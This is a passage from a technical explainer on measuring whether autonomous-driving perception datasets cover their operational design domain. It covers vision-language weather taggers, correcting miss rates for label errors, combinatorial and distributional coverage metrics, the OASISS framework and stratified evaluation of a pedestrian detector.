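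These scores measure only recall, so they don't show how often a model reports rain on a dry day. Ünal and colleagues measured false reports on Mapillary Vistas, a street-scene dataset with broader and more familiar categories. GPT-4o found 92% of the elements there, and 82% of its reports were correct. Gemini found 98%, and 71% of its reports were correct. They warn that such results can overstate how ready the models are for the finer ODD concepts. Most of their own images were taken in daytime, and all four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. They conclude that the models are not good enough to monitor an ODD on board but can help with offline work under human supervision, which would include labelling a dataset.

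### Why overall accuracy is misleading

Later in 2026, two groups tested how well Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, labels weather, and got very different results. Bao and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 7,450 frames. Agreement was 100% for time of day, 89% for visibility, 84% for weather, 82% for road structure and 77% for the type of surroundings. But only 4.4% of frames in the full dataset are rainy and 1.5% foggy. If the test frames were similar, a model could mislabel every rainy and foggy frame and lose only about six percentage points of agreement on weather.

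In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 100 frames for each combination of weather and time of day from a dataset recorded in northern Europe. The table shows the percentage of frames that the model labelled correctly, counting "fog" as correct for both light and dense fog.

| Weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89 | 90 |
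| Dense fog | 96 | 65 |
| Light fog | 56 | 9 |
| Clear | 75 | 21 |

The average over the eight combinations is 63%, compared with 84% in Bao and colleagues' data. The locations and prompts also differed, and Bao and colleagues smoothed the labels over each video, so the balanced sample explains only part of the gap. Some of the errors again concern definitions. The model answered "snow" for 53 of the 200 clear frames, and in 47 of these it also reported a snow-covered road. The failure on light fog at night is more serious for the pedestrian detector, whose ODD excludes fog. A team that relied on this model would wrongly leave nine out of ten such images in the test set.

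Rivera and colleagues had found a similar gap on 257 scenes from Germany. Their best model for weather was right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 score was 37.5%. That score combines missed and false tags for each kind of weather and weights every kind equally, however rare. Some tags had fewer than ten examples, so the exact score is uncertain.

Classifiers trained on labelled scenes are the main alternative to vision-language models. On BDD100K, Rivera and colleagues found that two such classifiers had higher accuracy than the vision-language models for both weather and type of surroundings, but lower F1 scores, which suggests that they did worse on rare classes. Further training can improve a general model. In *Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), models of the CLIP family, which score how well an image matches a piece of text, reached an F1 score of 91.1% after training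 on driving scenes and outperformed zero-shot GPT-4o.

Such training needs images labelled for every attribute at once, and these are scarce. *Multi-label Scene Classification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers seven attributes with 31,835 images, and notes that images are easier to collect for each attribute separately than for combinations of attributes. A classifier trained this way may still fail on particular combinations. In Yoo and colleagues' test, performance on light fog was worse at night than the daytime results suggested.

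### How label errors distort a miss rate

Suppose a test set has 100,000 frames with one pedestrian in each, and rain is falling in 1% of them. The detector misses 20% of pedestrians in rain and 5% otherwise. An automatic tagger finds 90% of the rainy frames and wrongly tags 2% of the dry ones as rain.

| Frames | Number | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy, tagged "rain" | 900 | 180 |
| Dry, tagged "rain" | 1,980 | 99 |
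| Rainy, not tagged | 100 | 20 |
| Dry, not tagged | 97,020 | 4,851 |

The tagger marks 2,880 frames as rain, but only 900 of them (31%) are rainy. The detector misses 279 pedestrians in the tagged frames, so its measured miss rate in rain is 9.7%. It would pass a 10% limit, even though it misses one in five pedestrians in actual rain. The false tags also inflate the count of rainy frames, so a script that requires 1,000 pedestrians in rain would accept a dataset with about 310.

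The tagger in this example is reasonably good. With rain in 1% of frames, the wiper figures from Bartos and colleagues imply that 34% of the frames tagged "rain" would be rainy. Their dry periods came from days with storms, so wiper use may produce fewer false alarms in ordinary dry weather. The distortion arises mainly because rain is rare. If rain were falling in 10% of the frames, 83% of the tagged frames would be rainy and the measured miss rate would be 17.5%.

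### Correcting the figure with a hand-checked sample

An engineer can correct the miss rate by checking a random sample of the tagged frames instead of relabelling all of them. If about 31% of the sample is rainy, then about 900 of the tagged frames are rainy and 1,980 are dry. Among the untagged frames, nearly all of which are dry, the miss rate is about 5%. At that rate, the dry tagged frames account for about 99 of the 279 misses. The remaining 180 misses come from the 900 rainy frames, which gives a miss rate of about 20% in rain.

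Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, derive the general formula, which also allows for rainy frames that the tagger missed:

*true miss rate in rain = (q × M − (1 − p) × U) / (p + q − 1)*

*p* is the share of tagged frames that are rainy, and *q* is the share of untagged frames that are dry. *M* and *U* are the miss rates measured in the tagged and untagged frames. In the example, (0.999 × 9.69% − 0.6875 × 5.02%) / 0.3115 gives 20%. If *p* + *q* is close to 1, a frame is about as likely to be rainy with the tag as without it, and no correction is possible.

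Gannamaneni and colleagues tried the correction on photographs of celebrities, for which they had both CLIP's tags and human labels. The model under test failed to recognise a person in 69% of the pictures of women wearing hats. With CLIP's tags, the measured failure rate was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. The uncorrected rate was too low for all seven groups they list, and the corrected rate was too high for six of them, which they consider the safer mistake.

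For driving data, 60 examples per attribute were checked by hand. In the rain example, a sample of 60 tagged frames would put the share of rainy ones at 31%, plus or minus 12 percentage points, and the corrected miss rate could be from about 16% to 29%. Checking 600 frames would narrow the miss rate range to about 18% to 22%.

Only about one in 970 of the untagged frames is rainy, so a sample of 60 will probably contain no rainy frames. But a sample with none is also compatible with 5% of the untagged frames being rainy. In that case, the corrected miss rate would rise only to about 22%, but the dataset would contain nearly 5,800 rainy frames instead of 1,000. A small sample can therefore correct a miss rate fairly well and still give a poor estimate of coverage.

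### When the tagger and the detector fail on the same images

The short formula assumes the detector does equally well on the rainy frames the tagger finds and on those it misses. This may be false, because the same things can make an image hard for both models. In a dark, blurred picture of drizzle, the tagger may miss the rain and the detector may miss the pedestrian.

Suppose that the detector misses 15% of pedestrians in the 900 rainy frames that the tagger finds and 65% in the 100 that it fails to find. The true miss rate in rain is still 20%, but the measured rate is now 8.1%, and correcting it with the formula gives only about 15%. Checking more of the frames tagged as rainy would not reveal the error, because the worst failures are among the 97,120 frames labelled dry, where 65 extra misses hardly change the average.

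Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the tagger's errors were not always independent of the tested model's errors. Their full formula has extra terms for this dependence, but they left them out in practice because estimating them takes a lot of human work. They also removed small pedestrians from their driving data, partly because neither CLIP nor people could label them reliably. Small pedestrians are often harder for a detector to find too, so the labels were least reliable where the detector was more likely to miss a pedestrian.

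Adding more taggers of the same type may not make the labels more reliable. Yoo and colleagues tested three vision-language models on light fog at night. The models recognised it in 9%, 5% and 4% of the frames, so a majority vote among them would also have missed it in most frames. The danger of shared errors is probably greatest when the tagger and the detector share a pretrained model or training images.

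A better check uses a source that doesn't depend on the camera image. For rain, an engineer can compare the visual tags with wiper and weather radar data, and have people review the frames where these sources disagree. No such instrument exists for dark clothing or umbrellas, so people have to check both tagged and untagged images. They should oversample images in which the detector missed someone, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

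## How can one measure whether a dataset covers an ODD?

Once every image has a label for each attribute, engineers can calculate coverage. To measure completeness, they count the conditions, or combinations of conditions, that occur in the dataset, which requires only the list of attributes and their values. To measure representativeness, they compare the proportions in the dataset with those on the road, so they also need to know how often each condition occurs in operation, which is much harder to find out. Label errors affect both measures, and a single dry image labeled "rain" can make a condition or combination appear covered when the dataset has no example of it.

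### Counting combinations

An ODD with ten attributes of four values each has 4^10, or 1,048,576, full combinations. Including each one just once would take over a million images, and many combinations are so rare that no one would ever record them. An eleventh four-valued attribute would quadruple the number of combinations.

Combinatorial coverage, which engineers borrowed from software testing, is less demanding. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) defines it as the share of valid *t*-way combinations that appear in a dataset, where a *t*-way combination is a choice of values for *t* of the attributes. With *t* = 2, the ten attributes form 45 pairs with 4 × 4 combinations each, for a total of 720. With *t* = 3, they form 120 groups with 64 combinations each, for a total of 7,680. Impossible combinations, such as snowfall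 at 30 °C, do not count as valid. Engineers must first divide continuous attributes, such as rain rate, into bands.

These numbers are manageable because each image has a value for all ten attributes and so covers 45 of the 720 pairs. A dataset therefore needs at least 16 images to cover every pair, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. But a few dozen images give very little evidence of how well a detector works, so full pairwise coverage is a weak requirement. A dataset that meets it can also lack combinations of three conditions. For example, it might show rain at night, dark clothing at night and dark clothing in rain, but have no image of someone in dark clothing on a rainy night.

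The same counts can be used to compare two datasets. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes set-difference coverage, which identifies combinations that appear in one set but not in another. If a fleet's recordings contain 600 of the 720 pairs and the training set lacks 30 of those 600, then the training set lacks 5% of the pairs the fleet has recorded. This comparison leaves out impossible combinations, since they never appear in the recordings, but it also leaves out possible combinations that the fleet has not yet recorded.

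### Projection coverage

One image per combination is rarely enough, and some combinations matter more than others. To deal with both problems, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, have experts give each value of each attribute a weight. The product of the weights is the number of images that a combination needs. If night has a weight of 20 and moderate rain a weight of 10, the dataset needs 200 images of moderate rain at night. To calculate the *k*-projection coverage, an engineer takes every group of *k* attributes, ignoring the others, and counts the images in each combination of their values up to the required number. The coverage is the total count divided by the total required. Because each count is capped, extra images of sunny afternoons can't make up for missing images of rainy nights.

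In one of their examples, six data points have three attributes, each with three possible values, and every value has a weight of 2. Three of the points share one combination of values, two share another, and the last has its own. Coverage is 15 out of 18, or 83%, for single attributes and 18 out of 108, or 17%, for pairs. By the same formula, it is 6 out of 216, or 3%, for all three attributes. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the weights and the number of attributes combined.

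With 20 attributes of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs of values from different attributes. Cheng and colleagues give 10,260 for combinations of three values, which seems to be a mistake, since 1,140 groups of three attributes with 27 combinations each make 30,780.

They also built a prototype for a camera system that detects the car in front. It used six attributes: the weather, the curvature of the road, the number of lanes, the lane the vehicle was in, whether there was a car ahead, and whether there was an oncoming car. Weather had three values and the others had two each. A vehicle can't be in the second lane of a single-lane road, so 72 full combinations and 69 pairs of values were possible. The team started with five images. An optimisation program repeatedly chose the combination that would add the most coverage, and a driving simulator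 produced an image of it. Six new images brought the dataset to 11 and gave it full pairwise coverage, though 11 images can include at most 11 of the 72 full combinations.

Experts assign weights to single values, so the weights can't capture a danger that arises only when two values occur together. If low sun and wet asphalt are each harmless but together produce blinding glare, the only way to require more images of the pair is to raise the weight of low sun or wet asphalt in every combination.

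### Do failures come from a few conditions at a time?

Combinatorial coverage assumes that a failure usually depends on only a few conditions, so testing all pairs or triples of conditions will expose most failures. This is plausible for conventional programs, whose branches usually check a few variables at a time. A fault that depends on two settings will normally appear whenever both are present, so one test is enough to find it. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) adapted the method for learned models in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, partly because it had worked well in software.

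There is good evidence that conditions interact in learned models too. The vision-language model that Yoo and colleagues tested did much worse on light fog at night than by day, but about equally well on snow by night and day. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes an experiment with heavy rain and a partly hidden object, in which several perception models disagreed strongly and detection came too late for a safe reaction. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for choosing driving-simulation tests, counts pairs as well as single categories because failures often arise from the interaction of context and behaviour. It combines both counts in one weighted score, so an engineer can't tell from the score alone which pairs are missing.

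These examples support testing pairs, but they don't show that pairs are enough. In one case from the study of rain and hidden objects, several adverse conditions together degraded perception even more.

The other half of the software argument, that one test is enough, does not apply to a pedestrian detector, which fails at some rate in each condition. If it misses 20% of pedestrians on rainy nights, a single test image has an 80% chance of showing no problem. Every cell therefore needs many images, which unweighted pairwise coverage does not require.

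The most direct evidence that coverage helps comes from tasks much simpler than driving. Cody and colleagues found that, on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, combinatorial coverage could select test sets that were hard for a model and training sets that made a model more robust. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. But images of digits don't vary in weather or traffic, and *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* notes that other researchers have criticised the use of combinatorial coverage on deep networks. A more convincing test for driving would train detectors on datasets of equal size but different pairwise coverage, then compare their miss rates on combinations of three or more conditions that neither dataset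 contained.

For now, combinatorial coverage is more useful for finding gaps than for proving that there are none. If no image is labelled both "moderate rain" and "night", the dataset has a definite gap that someone can fill. But covering every combination of labels shows only that each one appears in at least one image.

### Audits of public datasets

Published audits that measure how well a public dataset covers an ODD seem to be rare. The clearest one examines RailSem19, a set of 8,500 images taken from the front of trains and trams. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) calculated the dataset's pairwise projection coverage and found that it covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%.

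The test images included only sunny, rainy and cloudy weather, but the lack of fog could not lower this high score because fog was not on the list of values. If Sahu and Carlan had added it, fog would have formed a pair with every value of every other attribute, and all of these pairs would have been empty, which would have lowered the score. The labels they name in their description of the ODD are mostly objects, such as roads, fences and poles, so the score largely measures which objects appear together.

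They then added artificial fog to all the test images. The model, which marks the pixels that belong to the track and other objects, fell from 57.7% to 43.9% in mean IoU, the average overlap between the marked and true areas. They found a similar gap in GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs that has no label for snow. With artificial snow, the share of stop signs that a recognition model missed rose from 3.3% to 32.6%. The artificial look of the fog and snow may account for some of each change, so the figures aren't estimates of performance in real weather. The tests still show that a dataset can have nearly full coverage of the listed conditions and lack one that matters.

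Abbaspour and colleagues checked whether the documentation of KITTI, Waymo Open and other public road datasets addresses each of the ISO/PAS 8800 data properties. They credit a dataset with completeness if its documentation has explicit coverage targets or checks for missing metadata, and with representativeness if it analyses bias relative to the intended ODD. A developer can use this check to judge whether the documentation has enough information for a safety argument, but it doesn't measure how much of an ODD the images cover.

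*Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check for datasets of emergency vehicles. The check compares each image with an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and their properties, and flags variations with too few examples. Like the rail audit, it can find gaps only in what someone has described.

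Anyone who audits a public driving dataset has to choose an ODD to measure it against, because these datasets were not all collected for one particular vehicle. The same images might cover the ODD of a daytime motorway system well but that of a pedestrian detector badly.

### Comparing proportions

To measure representativeness, engineers treat the dataset and the road as two probability distributions over the same conditions and calculate the distance between them. The simplest measure is total variation distance. An engineer takes the difference between the two shares for each condition, ignores the signs, adds the differences and halves the sum:

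*TV = ½ × Σ |p − q|*

Here *p* is a condition's share of the dataset and *q* its share on the road. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no condition in common. A distance of 0.05 means that for any set of conditions, such as "all kinds of rain", the two shares differ by at most five percentage points.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*) / 2:

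*JSD = ½ × Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ × Σ q log₂(q/m)*

Terms in which *p* or *q* is zero count as zero. With base-2 logarithms, this measure also runs from 0 to 1. Each half is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. Using that divergence to compare the road directly with a dataset that lacks one of its conditions would give an infinite result, because the ratio would have a zero in the denominator. Comparing each distribution with the average of the two avoids this.

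The following invented example has two datasets for the pedestrian detector.

| Condition | Road | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Dry, night | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Rain, day | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Rain, night | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Total variation distance from the road | | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence from the road | | 0.0101 | 0.0005 |

Both datasets have two percentage points too much dry daylight and two too little of another condition, so their total variation distances are equal. But dataset A has no rainy nights, while dataset B has slightly too few dry nights. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 20 times larger for dataset A because it gives more weight to a large relative difference in a rare condition. Yet it is still only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a team that accepted anything below 0.05 would accept a dataset without a single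 rainy night. Completeness therefore needs a separate check, even when the distance is small.

The comparison also has to use combinations of conditions. Suppose that on the road 20% of pedestrians appear at night, 20% appear in rain, and 4% appear on rainy nights. A dataset could match the first two figures exactly and contain no rainy nights.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a method that its developers tried on two neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Engineers first check that the parts of the ODD contain enough data. They then calculate Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two categorical variables are related. The developers still interpret the results using general ranges, but they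 want to replace these with limits that are tighter for the parameters that matter more to safety. They leave the coverage of parameter combinations to later work.

### When the road distribution is uncertain

The table above treats the proportions on the road as known, but in practice engineers estimate them from weather archives, traffic counts and a limited amount of driving. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates a range for the distance instead of a single number. It limits the comparison to conditions that are in both the ODD and the target operational domain (TOD), where the vehicle will work.

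The method is Bayesian, which means that it combines a prior belief with observations. An engineer first writes down the expected share of each condition. The engineer then chooses a "prior strength", which is the number of observations that this belief is worth. The estimated share of a condition is:

*(prior strength × expected share + observations of the condition) / (prior strength + all observations)*

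Suppose an engineer expects 5% of pedestrians to appear on rainy nights, but 6 of the first 40 observed on the road do. The estimate is 13.9% with a prior strength of 5 and 11.7% with a prior strength of 20. Choosing the strength is a matter of judgement, so the engineer calculates the distance to the dataset with both values. If the road data grew to 60 out of 400, the estimates would be 14.9% and 14.5%, and the choice of strength would hardly matter.

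In the numerical example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, five attributes (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed) with two values each form 32 conditions. Some attributes depend on others. For example, adverse weather makes up 25% of highway driving but 37.5% of urban driving. The dataset consists of 1,600 synthetic scenarios that deliberately over-represent difficult conditions. For instance, adverse weather gets 1.4 times its normal weight and night 1.25 times. With prior strengths from 5 to 20, the total variation distance ranges from 0.0011 to 0.0045, and they conclude that the scenarios are highly representative.

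This conclusion looks doubtful. The published distances grow with the prior strength exactly as they would if the 1,600 scenarios had also served as the road observations. In that case, the calculation would mostly compare the scenarios with themselves. Comparing the scenarios directly with the stated baseline proportions gives a distance of about 0.106, more than 20 times the highest published figure. This larger distance is also more in line with a dataset that deliberately over-represents difficult conditions.

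The width of the range also captures only part of the uncertainty, because the example varies only the prior strength and keeps the expected shares fixed. If ten road observations matched the expected shares, the range would shrink to a single point, even though ten observations provide almost no information about 32 conditions. The general method also allows a range of expected shares, which would better reflect how little is known. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out, as a related problem for future work, that the scenarios and the estimate of road conditions often come from the same limited recordings, so they can share biases and appear to agree.

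### Adding probabilities to a written ODD

An ontology of an ODD divides it into classes, such as "urban road, night, moderate rain". In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) adds the probability that each class occurs in operation and calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology. Wiesbrock developed the idea for automated trains.

The probabilities matter because a classifier's measured accuracy depends on the mix of classes in the test data. For example, a classifier that tells cats from dogs might recognise 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both tests are correct, but a customer in Germany, where the ratio of dogs to cats is about 3 to 4, should expect an accuracy of 90.7%.

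For driving, nobody could write down a probability for every class, because ten attributes with four values each would need more than a million probabilities. Wiesbrock instead has engineers specify the overall share of each value, such as how often it rains or is night. They describe dependencies between attributes with simple functions, for example one that makes high temperatures more likely in summer than in winter. Algorithms then calculate a full distribution that fits this information, and engineers can draw random test cases from it.

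The dependencies need as much care as the shares. If 20% of pedestrians appear at night and 20% in rain, the share on rainy nights could be anything from 0 to 20%, depending on the functions the engineer chooses. Wiesbrock suggests checking these functions against real statistics where available.

Engineers can also use the probabilities to correct the results of an unrepresentative test. In the first tester's pictures, each cat gets a weight of 0.63, because cats make up 57% of the animals in Germany but 90% of the pictures. Each dog gets a weight of 4.29. The weighted accuracy is 90.7%, and the second tester would get the same answer using different weights. Reweighting makes the result less precise, because the first tester's 100 dogs now determine 43% of it. The margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 1,000 pictures in the right proportions.

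Reweighting also needs at least some test images in every class. Dataset A has no rainy nights, so reweighting cannot account for the detector's performance on them. If the detector misses 2.5% of pedestrians in the other conditions, its overall miss rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 4.5%, depending on how many it misses among the 2% of pedestrians who appear on rainy nights. An accurate estimate therefore depends on completeness as well as proportions.

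Reweighting still fails if the images within a class differ from what the vehicle will meet, for instance if the images of rainy nights all come from well-lit streets. Wiesbrock proposes dividing the classes further until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all cases within a class. Here, that would mean separating lit from unlit streets. Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone could do this systematically, and recommends making the classes as fine as possible. But finer classes contain fewer images each, so the miss rate in each class becomes less certain.

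Wiesbrock criticizes combinatorial methods, including that of Cheng and colleagues, because they ignore how often conditions occur. A combinatorial test set has roughly equal numbers of long-snouted and short-snouted dogs, whatever their proportions in the country. In Wiesbrock's earlier experiments, even a rough statistical model gave better estimates than a combinatorial selection. This objection is strong against reading an overall miss rate directly from a combinatorial test set, but weaker against using the set to find gaps. Reweighting can also correct the proportions afterwards if every relevant class has enough test images.

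### Which proportions should training and test data have?

Wiesbrock also wants training data to be complete and representative. Sahu and Carlan instead suggest methods such as oversampling for conditions with too few examples, and several of the guidelines for road and rail data allow oversampling. The datasets' different purposes explain most of this disagreement.

Ordinary training reduces the average error over all images, so if only 2% of the pedestrians appear on rainy nights, a large improvement there affects the average less than a slight improvement in dry daylight. Adding images of rainy nights gives them more weight in the average. The following invented figures compare two detectors, one trained on images in the proportions found on the road and one trained with extra images of rainy nights.

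| Miss rate | Trained in road proportions | Trained with extra rainy nights |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy nights | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| All other conditions | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Overall on the road, with 2% of pedestrians on rainy nights | 2.16% | 2.41% |
| On a test set with half its pedestrians on rainy nights | 6.0% | 2.7% |

The first detector misses fewer pedestrians overall, but only the second could meet the requirement to miss no more than 3% in each combination of light and rain. Oversampling is the right choice if the requirement applies to each condition or if misses on rainy nights are more dangerous, but not if the only goal is the lowest overall miss rate and all misses are equally serious.

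Wiesbrock gives an example of why a limit on the average miss rate is not enough. A system is required to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system roughly meets the requirement even though it is 200 times as likely to miss a person with dark skin. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must apply to each group separately. A developer whose system failed the limit for one group would probably need more training images of that group, even if the dataset already had the same proportions as the population.

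Wiesbrock's concern about training data makes most sense for accidental imbalances. If someone collects images from the internet without checking them, the model can learn unintended biases. But a team that deliberately triples its images of rainy nights knows what it has changed and can measure the effect in other conditions. It should still aim for a realistic variety of streets, clothing and lighting within those images, because 5,000 pictures of one rainy street would prepare the model poorly for other streets.

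For testing, a team can use equal numbers of pedestrians in all nine combinations of light and rain to estimate the miss rate in each. To estimate the overall miss rate, it can reweight those nine results or use a separate test set in which each combination is as common as it is on the road. The figures in the last row of the table, 6.0% and 2.7%, are not reweighted and apply to a road where half of the pedestrians appear on rainy nights.

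### OASISS

The University of Warwick and Wayve, a British company that develops learned driving systems, have combined checks of completeness and representativeness in one framework, OASISS ("ODD-based AI Safety In autonomouS Systems"). The framework has three steps, according to the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025).

The first step is to check completeness, which covers the conditions the vehicle is likely to meet as well as those in its ODD. The university gives the example of a vehicle that is not designed for snow but will drive in London, where it sometimes snows. For this vehicle, OASISS checks whether the training and test data include snow. SMIRK's developers, by contrast, left heavy snow out of their training data. Including snow makes sense if the scenes are used to test whether the vehicle notices that it is leaving its ODD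 and responds safely. Good results on those scenes alone would not be enough to add snow to the ODD.

In the second step, representativeness, OASISS compares how often conditions occur in the data with how often they occur in the area where the vehicle will drive. One example is the distribution of rainfall over time. In the third step, the acceptability argument, developers explain why their system is still safe if the data fall short of some requirements. This is reasonable, since no dataset will meet every requirement, but it means that someone has to judge the explanation instead of relying on the size of the gap alone.

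*OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy*, a blog post by MATT3R, which sells driving data, describes the outputs in more detail. To measure completeness, OASISS gives yes-or-no scores for scenarios, attribute values and "micro-parameters", which are details that an ODD usually leaves out, such as the reflectivity of a pedestrian's clothing, the wear on lane markings and glare on the windscreen. To measure representativeness, it divides continuous attributes into bands and calculates a divergence from the TOD. The micro-parameters could add umbrellas and dark clothing to the pedestrian detector's coverage check, if someone thinks of them and can label them. A yes-or-no score has the same weakness as pairwise coverage, because one image is enough for a "yes".

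Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick presented OASISS to GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles, at its 23rd session. This put OASISS before regulators, but it is not a regulatory requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *SOTIF and ADS Driving Safety Evaluations* (2025), the session was in September 2025, and Tsinghua University also presented a safety index there that includes how well a vehicle recognises the limits of its ODD. OASISS is part of DriveSafeAI, a project funded through a British government programme. According to the University of Warwick's *Test Scenario* page, the project's results will help to develop guidance through CAVPASS, the government's safety programme for self-driving vehicles.

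A separate UN group on AI in vehicles has drafted a catalogue of 23 risks, one of which is insufficient test coverage. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft lists existing standards and frameworks that could help with each risk, including ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU's AI Act.

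## How much does perception performance differ between weather, lighting and road conditions?

A perception system can do well in one condition and badly in another, even if the ODD allows both. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared crashes of cars with and without automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), the braking lowered the odds of hitting a pedestrian by about a third in daylight and on lit roads, but made no difference at night on unlit roads. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) reports that, within a single dataset, its detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones.

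The gap in perception performance between conditions depends on the sensor, the detector and how severe the condition is. It also depends on what else changes with the condition. For example, rainy nights and dry afternoons also differ in traffic and in where people walk.

### Splitting the test set

In attribute-stratified evaluation, an engineer splits the test set by one attribute, such as illumination, and calculates the miss rate and the false positives for each value, with an uncertainty interval for each figure. The engineer then repeats this for the other attributes and combinations of them. The following invented results are for the pedestrian detector, tested on ten images for every pedestrian because most street images have nobody in them.

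| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate (95% interval) | False positives per 1,000 images (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 7,000 | 105 | 1.5% (1.2–1.8%) | 0.4 (0.3–0.6) |
| Dry, night | 2,000 | 60 | 3.0% (2.3–3.8%) | 0.7 (0.4–1.2) |
| Rain, day | 800 | 24 | 3.0% (2.0–4.4%) | 0.8 (0.3–1.6) |
| Rain, night | 200 | 30 | 15.0% (10.7–20.6%) | 1.0 (0.1–3.6) |
| All | 10,000 | 219 | 2.2% (1.9–2.5%) | 0.5 (0.4–0.7) |

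The overall miss rate is well below the 3% limit, but the miss rate on rainy nights is 15%, five times the limit. Splitting the results by one attribute at a time would show only part of this problem, since the detector misses 4.1% of all pedestrians at night and 5.4% in rain. Darkness alone and rain alone each add 1.5 percentage points to the miss rate in dry daylight. If the two effects were additive, the miss rate on rainy nights would be 4.5%.

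The intervals also show which results are inconclusive. The measured miss rates for dry nights and rainy days are exactly at the limit, so the true rates could be above or below it. On rainy nights the detector produced two false positives in 2,000 images, too few to show whether it meets the limit of one per 1,000.

These intervals assume that every pedestrian is a separate test. If all 200 pedestrians on rainy nights came from three drives, the true uncertainty would be larger, because people on the same street in the same downpour are easy or hard to detect for the same reasons. Onyenweaku and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. They trained their detector three times, so one pedestrian could appear up to three times in their results. To account for this, they used a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data and measures how much the result varies. They sampled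 by pedestrian instead of by detection, keeping each pedestrian's results together. An engineer with driving data can sample by drive in the same way.

### Scores that mean the same in every stratum

Some common scores differ between two conditions even when the detector works equally well in both. In *meval*, a set of statistical tools for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against comparing average precision or F1 scores between groups in which the target is not equally common. The same applies to pedestrians. Suppose that 1,000 daytime images show 2,000 pedestrians and 1,000 night images show 200. In both sets, the detector finds 95% of the pedestrians and produces 100 false positives. In the daytime set, 1,900 of its 2,000 boxes are right, a precision of 95%. In the night set, only 190 of its 290 boxes are right, a precision of 66%. A detector could therefore fail a requirement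 based on mean average precision, like the one in Hawkins's traffic-sign example, at night only because there are fewer pedestrians. Miss rate and false positives per image don't depend on how common pedestrians are in this way.

The confidence threshold can create a different kind of gap. In a case study on chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen found that a model wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy more often in some racial groups than in others. Yet the model's ability to separate healthy from sick patients, measured over all possible thresholds, did not differ significantly between the groups. The same threshold produced a different balance of missed illnesses and false alarms in each group. Darkness could have a similar effect on a pedestrian detector by lowering all its confidence scores, so that it misses more people but mistakes fewer posters for people. An engineer could close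 much of that gap by lowering the threshold at night. If darkness increases both misses and false positives, however, changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

Pedestrian benchmarks use the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine thresholds that give between 0.01 and 1 false positive per image. This is fair for comparing detectors, but the running example allows only 0.001 false positives per image. To meet that limit, a detector would need a higher threshold than any of the nine, and it would miss more pedestrians than its benchmark score indicates.

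A team that compares many strata will also find some differences by chance. If nine strata are really alike, nine independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The largest of nine differences would have to be significant at a level of 0.05/9, or about 0.6%, the next at 0.05/8, and so on until one fails.

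They also limit the number of tests by comparing each group only with its opposite on every attribute. In the table above, this means comparing rainy nights with dry days. The comparison would detect the 15% miss rate, but it would also find a difference if darkness and rain each did some harm separately. Showing that the combination is especially bad requires all four rows. Their tools also let the user ignore groups below a minimum size. This makes sense for an overview, but in a safety case an engineer should list those groups as untested, since the rarest conditions are often the ones in doubt.

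### Results by occlusion, distance and place

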